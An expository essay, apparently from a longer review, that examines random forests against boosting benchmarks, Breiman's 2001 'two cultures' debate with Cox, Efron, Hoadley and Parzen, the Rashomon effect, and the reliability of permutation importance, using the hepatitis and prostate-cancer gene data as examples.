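Boosting has since improved more than forests have. Its main modern form, gradient boosting, fits each new tree to the error left by the earlier trees. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 methods on 51 data sets and rated them on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of doing better on a given comparison. With tuning, and with the predictions from different settings combined, forests scored 1201. The boosting program LightGBM scored 1532, which implies that it would do better than forests in about 87% of comparisons. RealMLP, a neural network, came first with 1569.

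*Beyond IID* covers 142 data sets, including many with groups or changes over time, and sets its Elo scale differently. Forests scored 962 there, tenth of 11 methods, ahead of only linear models. CatBoost, another boosting program, scored 1208. Some of the benchmark's creators also helped develop RealMLP and other neural networks in the comparison, but that doesn't affect the gap between forests and boosting. Forests have also lost their speed advantage, since LightGBM with default settings trained faster than a default forest and was more accurate.

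### Whether forests overfit

Breiman wrote that forests "do not overfit", citing the law of large numbers, but his theorem supports only the narrower claim that adding trees does not make a forest overfit. Hastie and colleagues point out that the limit a forest approaches as trees are added can still overfit, because an average of fully grown trees may follow the training data too closely. They found that limiting the size of the trees seldom helped much in practice.

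They describe a more serious weakness when few of the inputs matter. With two relevant inputs, 150 irrelevant ones and the usual F of about 12, there is only a 15% chance that the inputs considered at a branch include a relevant one. In their simulations, forests fell further behind boosting as that chance shrank.

Later papers disagreed about how to measure a forest's complexity. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) reported "double descent" in forests trained on images of handwritten digits, meaning that the error on new cases fell, rose and then fell again as complexity grew. It measured complexity by the number of end points while there was one tree, and after that by the number of trees. *Trees, Forests, Chickens, and Eggs* (2021) criticizes this hybrid measure. *To Bag is to Prune* (2020) objects that more trees mean more averaging, not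 more complexity, and Buschjäger and Morik (2021), in *There is no Double-Descent in Random Forests*, also conclude that the error has a single descent. The objection is convincing, since Breiman's first theorem explains why error levels off as trees are added.

### Why the randomness helps

Breiman thought that forests must reduce bias as well as variance, because they matched boosting in accuracy, but he could not identify the mechanism. Hastie and colleagues argued instead that averaging trees does not change their bias and that restricting the choice of inputs tends to increase it, so any gain over bagging has to come from lower variance.

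Whether the trade is worth making depends on the data. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *When do Random Forests work?*, simulated many kinds of data and found that forests tended to outperform bagging when the outputs were noisy or the inputs were correlated. Bagging tended to do better when many inputs were irrelevant or had extreme values. They also warn that researchers define bias and variance in different ways, so the same improvement can count as a reduction in either. *Understanding Randomization in Greedy Model Search* (2025) reports that researchers still do not fully agree on how the randomness improves prediction.

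Curth and colleagues argue that the usual definition of bias misses part of the benefit, because a forest can make predictions that none of its trees can. In their example, there are only two training cases, one with inputs (0, 0) and output 0, the other with inputs (1, 1) and output 1. Splitting on either input separates them perfectly, so a tree that splits on the first input and a tree that splits on the second are equally good. For a new case with inputs (1, 0), the first tree predicts 1 and the second predicts 0. A forest with equal numbers of both predicts 0.5 for the new case, and still predicts 0 and 1 for the two training cases.

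## The two cultures paper of 2001 and its critics

In *Statistical Modeling*, published in the same year as *Random Forests*, Breiman argued that statisticians should more often accept models that predict well but are hard to interpret, such as random forests, because their usual models gave interpretable answers that might be wrong. The journal *Statistical Science* printed the article with comments from David Cox of Oxford, Bradley Efron of Stanford, Emanuel Parzen of Texas A&M and Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, followed by Breiman's rejoinder.

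### Thirteen years of consulting

Breiman started out as a probability theorist. He left academia after seven years, worked as a freelance consultant for thirteen, and joined Berkeley in 1980. Many of his consulting projects required him to predict things such as the class of a submarine from its sonar returns or the cause of a traffic breakdown on a freeway.

In one of these projects, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to forecast ozone in Los Angeles so that it could issue smog alerts 12 hours earlier than the existing morning warnings. Breiman had readings on more than 450 weather variables. He fit large linear regressions, dropped the weaker inputs, added squares and products of the rest, and pruned again. The final equation raised too many false alarms, and the project failed.

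A second EPA project went better. The agency checked thousands of chemical compounds a year for toxicity. It could cheaply measure a compound's mass spectrum, which records the weights of the fragments that its molecules break into, but it needed a trained chemist to work out the structure from the spectrum. Many toxic compounds contain chlorine or a related element, so the agency wanted to know whether a computer could detect chlorine from the spectrum alone. The data covered 30,000 compounds of known structure, 25,000 for fitting and 5,000 for testing. Standard methods were hard to apply because the spectra varied in length. Breiman used knowledge of the traces chlorine leaves to design 1,500 yes-or-no questions that suited a spectrum of any length, and grew a decision tree from them. The tree correctly classified 95% of the compounds with chlorine and 95% of those without.

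Breiman left consulting convinced that accuracy on test data is the measure of a good model. His academic colleagues started from a model for the data. When he described decision trees to a prominent Berkeley statistician in the late 1970s, the statistician first asked what the model was.

The ozone equation was a linear regression, the most familiar data modeling tool, but Breiman judged it only by its forecasts. The cultures therefore differ in both the kind of function they fit and how they check it. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, recommends considering these differences separately, since an analyst can fit one culture's kind of function and check it the other's way.

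### What a fitted model can show

Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modeling culture and 2% to the algorithmic modeling culture, which also had many members in other fields. He gave no source for the figures, and Efron replied that the prediction culture around Stanford was a lot bigger than 2%.

Breiman first argued against the majority that the coefficients of a fitted equation describe the equation's mechanism, so conclusions drawn from them apply to nature's mechanism only if the two are alike. He recalled a study that tested whether a university discriminated against women in its salaries, using a linear regression of each faculty member's salary on gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The gender coefficient was statistically significant at the 5% level, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. But the significance calculation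 assumes that salary is a weighted sum of those inputs plus random noise. Breiman complained that analysts had published hundreds or thousands of such results without asking whether a linear model could have produced their data.

By 2001 statisticians commonly checked the assumption either with a goodness-of-fit test, which measures how surprising the data would be if the model were true, or by plotting the residuals, the gaps between predictions and outputs, and looking for patterns. Breiman thought both checks were too weak. He had once simulated a regression problem with seven inputs and an adjustable amount of nonlinearity, and standard tests did not reject the linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme. Peter Bickel and two colleagues also showed in theoretical work that a test has little power unless the analyst specifies in advance what kind of departure from the model to look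 for. One of the founders of residual plotting admitted at a 1993 seminar that it could not uncover a poor fit in more than four or five dimensions. Both checks also give only a yes or a no, so they don't show which model is best when several pass.

Breiman proposed instead to compare a model's predictions with the observed outcomes for the same cases. The closer they are on cases the analyst did not use to fit the model, the better the model reproduces the natural process.

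Breiman's criticism of the tests has held up well. Cox, the sharpest critic among the commentators, agreed that unfocused tests of a model are rarely helpful. Bradic and Zhu (2021), in *Comments on Leo Breiman's paper "Statistical Modeling"*, discussed the tests under the heading "Breiman was right". Their example is a standard test of whether numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It is good at detecting when too many numbers fall on one side of 0.5, but much weaker at detecting other kinds of unevenness.

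The argument about mechanisms is more open to dispute. Kass objects that Breiman held models to a standard they are rarely meant to meet. Kass sees a statistical model as an approximation that describes regularity and variation for some purpose, and thinks the analyst's job is to find out what would make it fail. His example is Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace's 1964 study of the *Federalist* papers, 85 anonymous essays in favor of ratifying the US Constitution. Historians could not agree whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison wrote 12 of them. Mosteller and Wallace modeled how often each man used 165 selected words, based on 70 essays whose authorship was settled. The evidence favored Madison for all 12, decisively for ten and strongly for the other two. They then checked whether a few words had too much influence, whether correlations between words mattered, and whether simpler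 methods agreed.

The study is a fair answer to the claim that a model must copy nature's mechanism to be useful, since nobody believes that Madison chose words by drawing from a probability distribution. It is a weaker answer to Breiman's complaint about ordinary practice, because few analysts work with that much care. Authorship is also a classification problem, and analysts can test any method from either culture on essays whose author is known.

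### Simplicity and accuracy

Breiman next argued that simplicity and accuracy conflict in prediction, a claim he named after Occam's razor, the principle that simpler is better. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He had seen the appeal of a readable model when he showed a group of Colorado judges a large tree about delays in criminal trials. One question in the tree singled out a district with longer delays, and on the way out he heard a judge say he had known that the people there were dragging their feet.

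Breiman advised analysts to find the most accurate model first and then try to understand it. "The goal is not interpretability, but accurate information," he wrote, and he thought an analyst could extract that information from a random forest by measuring how much each input matters.

Hoadley replied that Fair, Isaac had been building models that were both accurate and readable since the 1960s. A credit scorecard divides each fact about a borrower, such as the number of recent late payments, into ranges, assigns points to each range, and adds up the points. Clients insisted on being able to understand the result, and sometimes lawyers and regulators had to approve it. One of Hoadley's models, the Fat Scorecard, used 27 facts and 162 weights. It slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network, which had 2,000 weights and was developed on the same data. He built the scorecard with logistic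 regression, but only one of the 162 weights was statistically significant, so he had to ignore the usual advice on how to use that method. He didn't claim that the approach would work on every data set.

Breiman answered that Fair, Isaac's method was an exception. He cited unspecified developments in algorithmic modeling and told a story about a money manager who picked stocks with large neural networks. To satisfy clients, the manager fitted trees to the networks' inputs and outputs and showed the clients the trees. Breiman took this as proof that one can "finesse" interpretability. But the manager invested the clients' money using the networks, not the trees, and Breiman didn't say how often the two agreed.

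Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, sides with Hoadley and calls readable, accurate models the norm for noisy problems, a broad class in which cases with identical inputs can have different outputs, as in medicine, credit and criminal justice. Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy because the simple models he had in mind were linear equations and CART trees. A linear equation forces risk to rise or fall steadily with age, while a scorecard can let it fall and then level off. CART never searches for the best tree as a whole, so an accurate small tree may exist even when CART's accuracy is mediocre. Computers can now find such trees in seconds or minutes.

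Rudin's group develops these methods, and a general claim about noisy data needs more support than a scorecard and a mathematical argument. But the criticism of Breiman's reasoning is sound, because he compared forests with the trees that CART happened to find and drew a conclusion about simple models in general. His claim does hold for image recognition and language processing, where the input almost entirely determines the label and very complex networks are the most accurate models.

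### Many inputs as a blessing

The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase "the curse of dimensionality" for the difficulties that come with many inputs. Analysts had long responded by reducing the inputs to a few before fitting a model. Breiman suggested instead adding thousands of features computed from the original inputs, each of which might hold a little information. Amit and Geman had done this with their shallow trees. On a test of 50,000 handwritten numerals, their error was 0.7%, close to the limit of human readers.

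His other example was the support vector machine, which Vladimir Vapnik had developed. It treats each case as a point in space and looks for a flat boundary between two categories that leaves the widest possible gap. If no flat boundary separates them, the analyst adds products of the inputs as new features and tries again. With 30 inputs, adding all products of up to four of them gives about 40,000 features. One would expect such a model to overfit badly. Vapnik proved, however, that when a separating boundary exists,

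expected error ≤ (expected number of support vectors)/(N − 1)

where N is the number of training cases and the support vectors are the points closest to the boundary. With 10,001 training cases and an average of 200 support vectors, the expected error is at most 2%, however many features there are. The number of support vectors tends to grow as features are added, so the protection has limits.

Cox warned that with many inputs, a perfect boundary is likely to turn up anyway, and its position may be unstable. Cross-validation and the bootstrap might then give a misleading impression of stability, though he considered this an empirical question for each application. For handwritten numerals, the results supported Breiman. A support vector machine with products of up to four inputs had a test error of 1.1% on one large collection. But Breiman's broader claim that newer methods thrive on variables,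 "the more the better", was too strong. Simulations by Hastie and colleagues showed that forests perform less well relative to boosting when most of the inputs are irrelevant.

### Prediction under changed conditions

Breiman wrote as if the main goal were to predict well for today's cases. Cox preferred to start with a question or a scientific hypothesis and then consider what data could be used to address it. Many such questions concern conditions unlike those in the data. His examples were how the human form of mad cow disease would progress in Britain and how a 10% cut in the medical use of X-rays would affect US cancer rates. He argued that such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. He accepted that a purely empirical method could be better for short-term forecasts of floods or the economy.

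In the rejoinder, Breiman said that he too always started with an objective, and he agreed with Cox about changed conditions. He wrote that when a decision is necessary but there is too little data for prediction, it is reasonable to build a model from the available data, scientific common sense and knowledge of the subject.

He conceded more here than he seems to have noticed. He attributed the difficulty to a shortage of data, but more data of the same kind often would not help. If two inputs are always equal, for example, more cases would not show how to divide the weight between them. The same problem arises in every question about the effect of a new policy or treatment. Miller, Foti and Fox (2021), in *Breiman's two cultures*, give the example of forecasting blood sugar in diabetes. A flexible model can forecast well on ordinary records and still give wrong answers about what would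 happen if the patient changed the insulin dose. Patients in those records choose their doses in response to meals and blood sugar, so the model can learn the pattern of their choices instead of the effect of insulin. Miller and colleagues say that Breiman's division leaves out mechanistic models, which scientists derive from knowledge of the process, and they favor combining these with flexible methods.

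Conditions can also change without anyone intervening. Hoadley pointed out that a test sample is usually a random sample of the current population, while a lender will use the model on future borrowers. Fair, Isaac rebuilt some of its main products every 18 to 24 months for this reason. Breiman agreed and recommended refitting on data from the new context. Refitting works for a lender with a steady supply of new borrowers, but not for a decision that must be made before the new conditions exist.

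Cross-validation treats the test cases as statistically equivalent to the new cases of interest. Kass finds this appropriate in many business and policy settings but "staggeringly strange" in most of science, where researchers trust a result because it holds in different laboratories, with different instruments and even in different species.

Breiman and Cox also disagreed about what ordinary statisticians do. Cox called Breiman's picture of mainstream statistics a caricature, though one with some truth in it. Breiman had complained that medical journals treated the Cox model for survival times as a default. Cox replied that his original paper on the model had compared it with several alternatives. Breiman answered that users of standard software packages outnumber careful modelers by at least 100 to 1, so they are the mainstream. The two men were describing different groups, and each was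 probably right about his own. Breiman was less fair to accuse Cox of defending data models to the exclusion of everything else, since Cox had written that excluding Breiman's kind of work would impoverish the subject.

### Prediction and causes

Efron began his comment by saying that the article looked, at first and second glance, like an argument against scientific insight and in favor of black boxes. He wrote that prediction by itself is "only occasionally sufficient". A post office can use any method that reads addresses correctly, he argued, but the ultimate goal of most statistical studies is to find causes.

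Breiman replied that science has always moved from simple models to complex ones. Physicists accept the equations of general relativity, which are harder to understand than Newton's, and extract what information they can. He also argued that accuracy matters to people looking for causes. If a model of patient survival is barely more accurate than predicting that everyone survives, there is little reason to trust the factors it picks out.

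That is a good reason to distrust an inaccurate model, but it doesn't follow that the most accurate model is the closest to the truth. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, uses a standard formula to show why the two can come apart:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

The noise is the same for every model. Someone who wants to test a causal theory tries to keep the bias low, so that the fitted function matches the theory. Someone who wants predictions minimizes the sum of bias² and variance. Suppose the correct equation has no bias but a variance of 4, because it has many weights to estimate from few cases. An equation that wrongly leaves out one cause might have a bias of 1 and a variance of 2, for a total of 3, and would therefore predict better than the correct one.

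The contest that Netflix launched in 2006 to improve its predictions of film ratings shows how much the goals of prediction and explanation can differ. One of the leading teams found that information about actors and directors did not improve its best models, but that knowing which films a person had chosen to rate was useful. Blending many models also helped. Explaining why people like certain films would require the information about the films and a model that people can interpret, unlike the blend. Shmueli concludes that algorithmic modeling suits prediction and description but not causal explanation.

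Shmueli also gives evidence for Breiman's complaint that researchers neglect prediction. She and a colleague had earlier searched 1,072 papers in two leading information systems journals. They found 52 empirical papers with predictive claims, of which only seven properly built or tested a predictive model.

One way to reconcile the goals is to pursue them in separate steps. Pearl (2020), a computer scientist known for work on causal reasoning, credits Breiman with separating the fitting of data from its interpretation, and writes that this idea has stood the test of time. In Pearl's version, the analyst uses a causal model to determine what to estimate, and can then safely use uninterpretable algorithms to make the predictions.

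The word "safely" needs qualification, because Bradic and Zhu tested an arrangement of this kind and it often failed. They simulated patients, some of whom received a treatment, and estimated the treatment's average effect. Random forests predicted each patient's outcome with and without the treatment, and the chance of receiving it. A standard formula combined these predictions to correct for differences between treated and untreated patients, and produced 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true effect in 95% of repetitions.

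| Simulation | Intervals containing the true effect, 1,000 patients | Intervals containing the true effect, 6,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| First design, 2 inputs | 83.5% | 94% |
| First design, 20 inputs | 56.6% | 32.5% |
| Second design, 200 inputs | 18.5% | 0.1% |

With 20 or 200 inputs, more data made the intervals worse. With 200 inputs, the estimates clustered more tightly around a wrong value as the amount of data grew. Bradic and Zhu suspect, but do not know, that forests approach the right answer too slowly for the formula to work. They simulated only forests, so their results don't show that other flexible methods would fail, or that a conventional regression would do better on real data. But the results are evidence against Breiman's broad claim that algorithmic models give better information about the underlying mechanism.

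### What became of the two cultures

Parzen thought that statistics had many cultures and that Breiman had described only two. He recalled specialist workshops where a main topic was why not all statisticians thought like the participants. Breiman did not strongly contest this, but he liked the clarity of asking whether an analyst models the inside of the box.

Later commentators have revised Breiman's division in several ways, many of them in a 2021 anniversary issue of the journal *Observational Studies*. In *Reasoning Using Data*, Baiocchi and Rodu (2021) distinguish three kinds of reasoning. The first two, reasoning from models and reasoning from outcomes, correspond to Breiman's cultures. The third relies on how researchers obtained the data, as in a randomized trial or a random sample. This third kind is a useful addition because a well-run trial can support a causal conclusion without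 an elaborate model or high predictive accuracy.

McCormick (2021), in *The "given data" paradigm undermines both cultures*, objects that both sides take the data as given and argue about what to do next. In countries where most people die outside hospitals, for example, official records of causes of death are very sparse, and deciding where to collect more data may matter more than the choice of model. Researchers also interview relatives, use an algorithm to predict each cause of death from the answers, and fit a regression to the predicted causes. Such a study belongs to both cultures, and the regression has to allow for errors in the predictions. Cox had suspected in 2001 that weak data and study design limit conclusions more often than poor analysis does. Breiman's work on the 1990 US census supports Cox's suspicion. After reading thousands of pages of evaluation documents, Breiman concluded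 that the proposed adjustments to the count were largely the result of bad data, and said that no amount of modeling could have settled the question.

Statisticians have largely adopted Breiman's practical advice. In *Beyond Two Cultures*, Freeman, Sperger and colleagues (2021) write that algorithmic methods went from controversial to commonplace among statisticians in twenty years, though they also point to prominent failures. *Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021) observes that new readers may find many of his recommendations uncontroversial. It attributes the progress to statisticians who analyzed methods such as random forests within traditional theory, rather than to statisticians switching from one culture to the other. This fits Efron's forecast that interest in prediction would invigorate traditional inference instead of replacing it.

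The gap between the two cultures has not closed everywhere. Mukhopadhyay and Wang (2020), in *Breiman's "Two Cultures" Revisited and Reconciled*, thought it had grown, especially since the rise of deep learning (neural networks with many layers). *Statistics at a Crossroads; Who is for the Challenge?* (2025) still quotes Breiman's charge that commitment to data models kept statisticians away from interesting problems. It says the profession's main job is now to develop methods that meet the needs of data analysis, and it keeps data models as a way to study why successful algorithms work.

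### Neural networks and support vector machines

Breiman's record of predicting which methods would succeed is mixed. In the rejoinder, he recalled going to a machine learning conference in 1992 as a grim skeptic about neural networks and leaving convinced, because they solved hard prediction problems more accurately than anything he had seen. But in the article, he wrote that support vector machines had proved more accurate than neural networks and were "beginning to supplant" them.

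He had some evidence for this. On a set of handwritten zip codes, a support vector machine had an error of 4.1%, against 5.1% for a neural network that researchers at AT&T had designed for the task. Bradic and Zhu are therefore wrong that nobody at the time tested neural networks for predictive accuracy. But the test set had only 2,007 images, so the support vector machine made about 20 fewer errors. Efron warned in the same issue that new methods always look better than old ones, partly because researchers put less effort into tuning the old ones, and he gave as one example the belief that support vector machines are better than neural networks.

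Neural networks have instead proved superior for images and language, as Rudin notes, and researchers in those fields rarely use support vector machines. Large language models are an especially strong case for algorithmic modeling because, according to *"Rebuilding" Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026), they make little use of the rules of syntax and meaning that earlier language researchers relied on. Breiman was right that algorithms with no explicit model of the data would solve problems that data modelers could not, but he was wrong about which algorithm would solve them.

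Rudin says that all the main methods perform about equally well on noisy data, and that neural networks have not brought any meaningful improvement and cannot. The claim about neural networks is too strong, since one came first in the TabArena comparison. However, the comparison's Elo ratings reflect how often a method wins, not by how much, so Rudin could still be right that the differences in accuracy are usually small.

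## The Rashomon effect and the dispute over which variables matter, 2001

Breiman's advice to start from the most accurate model is hard to follow when several models tie for the highest accuracy but explain the data differently. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman argued that such ties are normal. Later in the article, he nevertheless used a random forest to identify which measurements mattered for the survival of hepatitis patients. Two commentators, Efron and Hoadley, doubted that this question had a definite answer.

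### Many models with about the same error

Breiman's main example of the Rashomon effect was subset selection in linear regression. There are 142,506 ways to choose five inputs from 30, and each gives a different regression. An analyst usually reports the one with the lowest error. Breiman wrote that many others generally have errors within 1% of the lowest, whether the analyst measures error on the training data or on a test set.

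Breiman illustrated this with three equations whose errors were within 1% of each other. Together they used 14 different inputs. Only x₈ appeared in more than one equation, with a weight of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in another. He called the equations "possible pictures" and named no data set behind them, so they illustrate the effect but are not evidence that it occurs.

Breiman drew on his own experiments for trees and neural networks, describing each in a sentence or two. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training cases, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, starting from new random weights each time. The runs ended at 32 distinct minima, which are settings of the weights that no small change can improve. Their test errors were about equal, but he wrote that each minimum gave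 a different picture.

He didn't explain how he told the minima apart. If he counted networks as different when they differed only in the order of their hidden units, there were fewer than 32 real alternatives. His remark about different pictures suggests that he didn't count them this way, but the article doesn't give enough detail to check.

Others had noticed such ties before Breiman. He quoted a 1989 textbook in which Peter McCullagh and John Nelder warned that data often point almost equally to several possible models. Breiman complained that people who used models ignored this warning. He wrote that medical journals did not treat it as an issue that two survival models could fit equally well but lead to different conclusions.

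### Instability and averaging

Breiman connected the Rashomon effect to instability, which he thought occurs when many models have close to the minimum error. An analyst who cuts a logistic regression from 15 inputs to four has 1,365 sets of four to choose from. After a small change in the data, the analyst may well choose a different set and reach different conclusions.

Breiman suggested combining the competing models. He cited work by Arena and colleagues, who had bagged logistic regressions that classified chemicals as toxic or harmless, with each regression cut from 15 inputs to four. The bagged model was more stable than a single four-input model and significantly more accurate on a test set. Breiman called this "one possible fix" and wrote that the problem needed serious attention.

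Averaging improves the predictions more than the explanation. As with bagged trees, the analyst no longer has a short list of inputs to report. Other equations can also still fit about as well, even when the procedure is stable. Finding out which inputs matter in a bagged model or a forest requires a way to score them.

### Permutation importance

Breiman proposed such a score in *Random Forests*. Researchers now call it permutation importance, and it uses each tree's out-of-bag cases, the ones missing from its bootstrap sample:

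1. Grow the forest and record its ordinary out-of-bag error.
2. Choose one input. For each tree, shuffle that input's values among the tree's out-of-bag cases and leave the other inputs alone.
3. Run the altered cases through the tree and save its votes.
4. For each case, take the most common vote among the trees that did not train on it. Compare these answers with the true categories to get a new error rate.
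5. Report the percentage by which the new error rate exceeds the ordinary one, and repeat for every other input.

Suppose a forest makes 30 out-of-bag mistakes on 200 patients, and 42 after the analyst shuffles the blood pressure values among them. The importance of blood pressure is then the 12 extra mistakes divided by the original 30, or 40%. Shuffling an input that the forest barely uses would leave the count near 30.

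The score measures how much this forest depends on an input, not how well another forest could do without it. For example, in Breiman's results on the diabetes data, variable 2 (he calls inputs "variables") had by far the highest score, followed by variables 8 and 6. A forest that used only variable 2 had an error of 29.7%, compared with 23.1% for all eight inputs. Adding variable 6 lowered the error to 26.4%, but adding variable 8 instead lowered it only to 29.4%.

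Breiman explained this by imagining two identical inputs. The forest uses each about equally often, so shuffling either one raises the error by the same amount. But once a forest has one, the other adds nothing. Similarly, variable 8 carried some of the same information as variable 2.

### The hepatitis data

Breiman's main demonstration used the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. Each record had 19 inputs, which he referred to only by number. Predicting that everyone survives gives an error rate of 32/155, or 20.6%, so a useful model needs a lower error rate.

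Peter Gregory of the Stanford Medical School had earlier concluded that variables 6, 12, 14 and 19 were important. Persi Diaconis and Efron then applied a similar selection procedure to 500 bootstrap samples. The procedure selected none of the four variables in more than 60% of the samples, and they concluded that nobody should take Gregory's list too seriously.

Breiman fitted a logistic regression to all 19 variables and ranked them in the usual way, by dividing each weight by its standard error, a measure of the weight's uncertainty. Variables 7 and 11 ranked highest. He then grew a random forest, in which variables 12 and 17 had the highest permutation importance scores. To check the two rankings, he refitted both kinds of model with only the top variables.

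| Inputs used | Error of logistic regression | Error of random forest |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 17.4% | 12.3% |
| 7 and 11 | 22.9% | not reported |
| 12 only | 15.7% | 14.3% |
| 17 only | 19.3% | 14.3% |

These results support Breiman's choice of variables. A logistic regression on variables 7 and 11 did worse than predicting that everyone survives. A forest with only variable 12 did better than a logistic regression with all 19 inputs. A forest with only variable 17 did as well as the one with only variable 12, and a forest with both did no better. The two variables were highly correlated, and Breiman called them surrogates for each other. He concluded that either one provided virtually all of the predictive capability. That slightly overstates the result, since a single variable gave about three-quarters of the full forest's improvement over the 20.6% baseline.

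The results give weaker support to Breiman's preference for algorithmic models. With variable 12 alone, logistic regression came within 1.4 percentage points of the forest, or about two patients in 155, so the logistic curve suited the data fairly well. The more likely problem was estimating 19 weights from so few patients. An analyst could have found variable 12 without a forest by trying the inputs one at a time and comparing errors on held-out patients. The scoring method was not the main problem either, since Breiman also computed permutation importance for the full logistic regression, and neither 12 nor 17 was among its top three variables.

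The tie between the two single-variable forests is a small example of the Rashomon effect. A doctor deciding what to treat would need to know whether variable 12 affects survival, whether variable 17 does, or whether both merely reflect some other feature of the disease, but the error rates can't show which is true.

### Accuracy as a reason for trust

Breiman concluded from his examples that models with higher predictive accuracy give more reliable information about the process behind the data. That is a fair reason to distrust the full logistic regression's ranking of variables, but accuracy may not be enough to choose between the accounts given by two good models.

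Two models can be nearly tied on test data even when one is much further from the truth, as Efron (2020) shows with a simple calculation in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*. In his example, an analyst summarizes 25 noisy measurements of a quantity by either their average or their median. As an estimate of the true quantity, the median has an expected squared error 57% larger than the average's. As a prediction of the next measurement, its error is only 2% larger, because most of that error comes from noise in the new measurement.

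Accuracy can even improve for reasons unrelated to the subject. *Bridging Breiman's Brook* describes experiments in which adding inputs of pure noise made bagged trees and forests more accurate, sometimes dramatically, when the outputs were very noisy. A test would correctly show that those inputs improve accuracy, but an analyst would be wrong to conclude that they are connected to the outcome.

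Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, tested whether accuracy was associated with the stability of importance rankings. They split benchmark data sets into training and test cases 100 times, refitted a range of models each time, and measured how much the lists of top inputs overlapped. They found no association. On one genetic data set, permutation importance with a random forest gave an average overlap above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, while every other method scored below 0.3.

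This counts against Breiman's rule, though not decisively. A method that chose the same wrong input every time would be perfectly stable, so stability doesn't establish correctness. The methods also had similar accuracy on most of the data sets, which would make a link hard to detect. *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations* (Liu and Udell, 2020) found that where many methods predicted accurately, the simpler ones gave better interpretations by the paper's two proposed measures, which also fits Breiman's rule poorly.

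### Efron's count and Hoadley's argument

Breiman thought he could explain why Diaconis and Efron had found no dominant variable. If variables 12 and 17 can substitute for each other, a model that includes one tends to leave out the other, so each is selected less often than it would be without the other. Diaconis and Efron had listed the selected variables for ten of their samples, and one or the other of the two appeared in seven.

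Efron replied with the complete count. Variable 12 or 17 appeared in 60% of the bootstrap samples, but variable 19 alone appeared in 59%. By this measure the pair was hardly more important than a variable that the forest had not singled out. Breiman could have answered that the counts came from a selection procedure he already distrusted. Neither man reported how well variable 19 predicts on its own. Efron asked in what sense any of the three was "important" and called this an interesting question for statistical inference, without claiming that variable 19 was the right answer.

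Hoadley had seen the Rashomon effect at Fair, Isaac. When he built the Fat Scorecard, he could choose from 36 facts about each borrower. Every model he fitted with 27 to 36 of them performed equally well on the test sample, so he kept the smallest, which left out nine.

He then argued that measuring a variable's importance might be impossible. He started from what he jokingly called the "Ping-Pong theorem", the idea that if his company showed Breiman its best model, Breiman could build a random forest that beat it, and the company could then build a scorecard that beat the forest. From this he inferred that for any accurate model in which x₁ is important, there is an equally accurate model in which x₁ has no importance because the model does not use it.

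Hoadley's claim can't hold everywhere. If the output is a copy of x₁ and no other measurable variable is related to x₁, every model without x₁ will do worse. The claim is plausible where inputs overlap heavily, as they do in a borrower's payment history. It also fits the hepatitis data, where variable 17 could replace variable 12. Hoadley even thought lenders would be wise to avoid models with a dominant input, because that input's relationship to the outcome might change.

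By this argument, permutation importance does not measure what people usually mean by importance. *Bridging Breiman's Brook* points out that someone who asks whether an input is important generally wants to know whether a model could be just as accurate without it. To find out, the analyst has to rebuild the model without that input, not just shuffle its values in the test cases.

### Breiman's admission

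In his rejoinder, Breiman conceded that the meaning of importance had puzzled him "on and off for quite a while". Statisticians had always defined it by the procedure they used to measure it, such as deleting inputs or dividing weights by their standard errors, and he thought both of these could mislead. He preferred to call an input important if deleting it seriously hurts prediction. But he saw that this definition fails for two highly correlated inputs, since deleting either one changes prediction little and deleting both may hurt it greatly. Permutation importance in a forest identifies both. He wrote that importance still lacked a satisfactory theoretical definition and that the problem "begs for research", though he put more faith in the variables that an accurate model identifies.

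Part of the difficulty is that "importance" has several reasonable meanings. *Remembering Leo Breiman* distinguishes a variable that predicts the outcome well by itself from one whose removal makes the others predict less well. In the hepatitis data, variables 12 and 17 are both important in the first sense, at least in a forest, but perhaps neither is in the second, because each can replace the other. The article also suggests judging a group of interchangeable variables as a unit. That would suit this pair, although Breiman did not report the error of a forest without both. Twenty years after his admission, *Bridging Breiman's Brook* still described the definition of importance as "somewhat murky".

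### Removing the important genes

Importance scores became a natural tool for analyzing genetic data. Breiman's article used them to rank 4,682 genes in 81 lymphoma samples, and he reported that statisticians at some major drug companies used forests for this kind of work. Efron later ran the test implied by Hoadley's argument, using the activity levels of 6,033 genes in 102 men, 52 with prostate cancer and 50 without.

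Efron trained a forest on a random half of the men, and it misclassified only one of the other 51. The forest used only 348 genes. Efron ranked the genes by the total reduction in impurity from all the branches that used each one, which was a different score from Breiman's. He then removed the top-ranked genes from the data, grew a new forest, and counted its mistakes on the test cases.

| Top genes removed | Mistakes on 51 test cases |
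|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 |
| 40 | 2 |
| 80 | 2 |
| 160 | 2 |
| 348 | 0 |

With only 51 test cases, differences of one or two mistakes mean little, but there is no sign that the error rises. The last forest in the table was grown without any of the original 348 genes and used 364 others. Efron removed those as well, and a forest grown on the remaining 5,321 genes made one mistake. This is much stronger evidence than Breiman's three equations, because these forests used entirely different genes and predicted about equally well on real data. It also supports Hoadley's argument for this data set, since no gene or small group of genes was necessary.

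Efron's explanation is that a great many genes are weakly correlated with prostate cancer, and that many different combinations of them predict it almost perfectly. He concluded that the scores could not be used for attribution, his term for deciding which individual inputs have a real effect.

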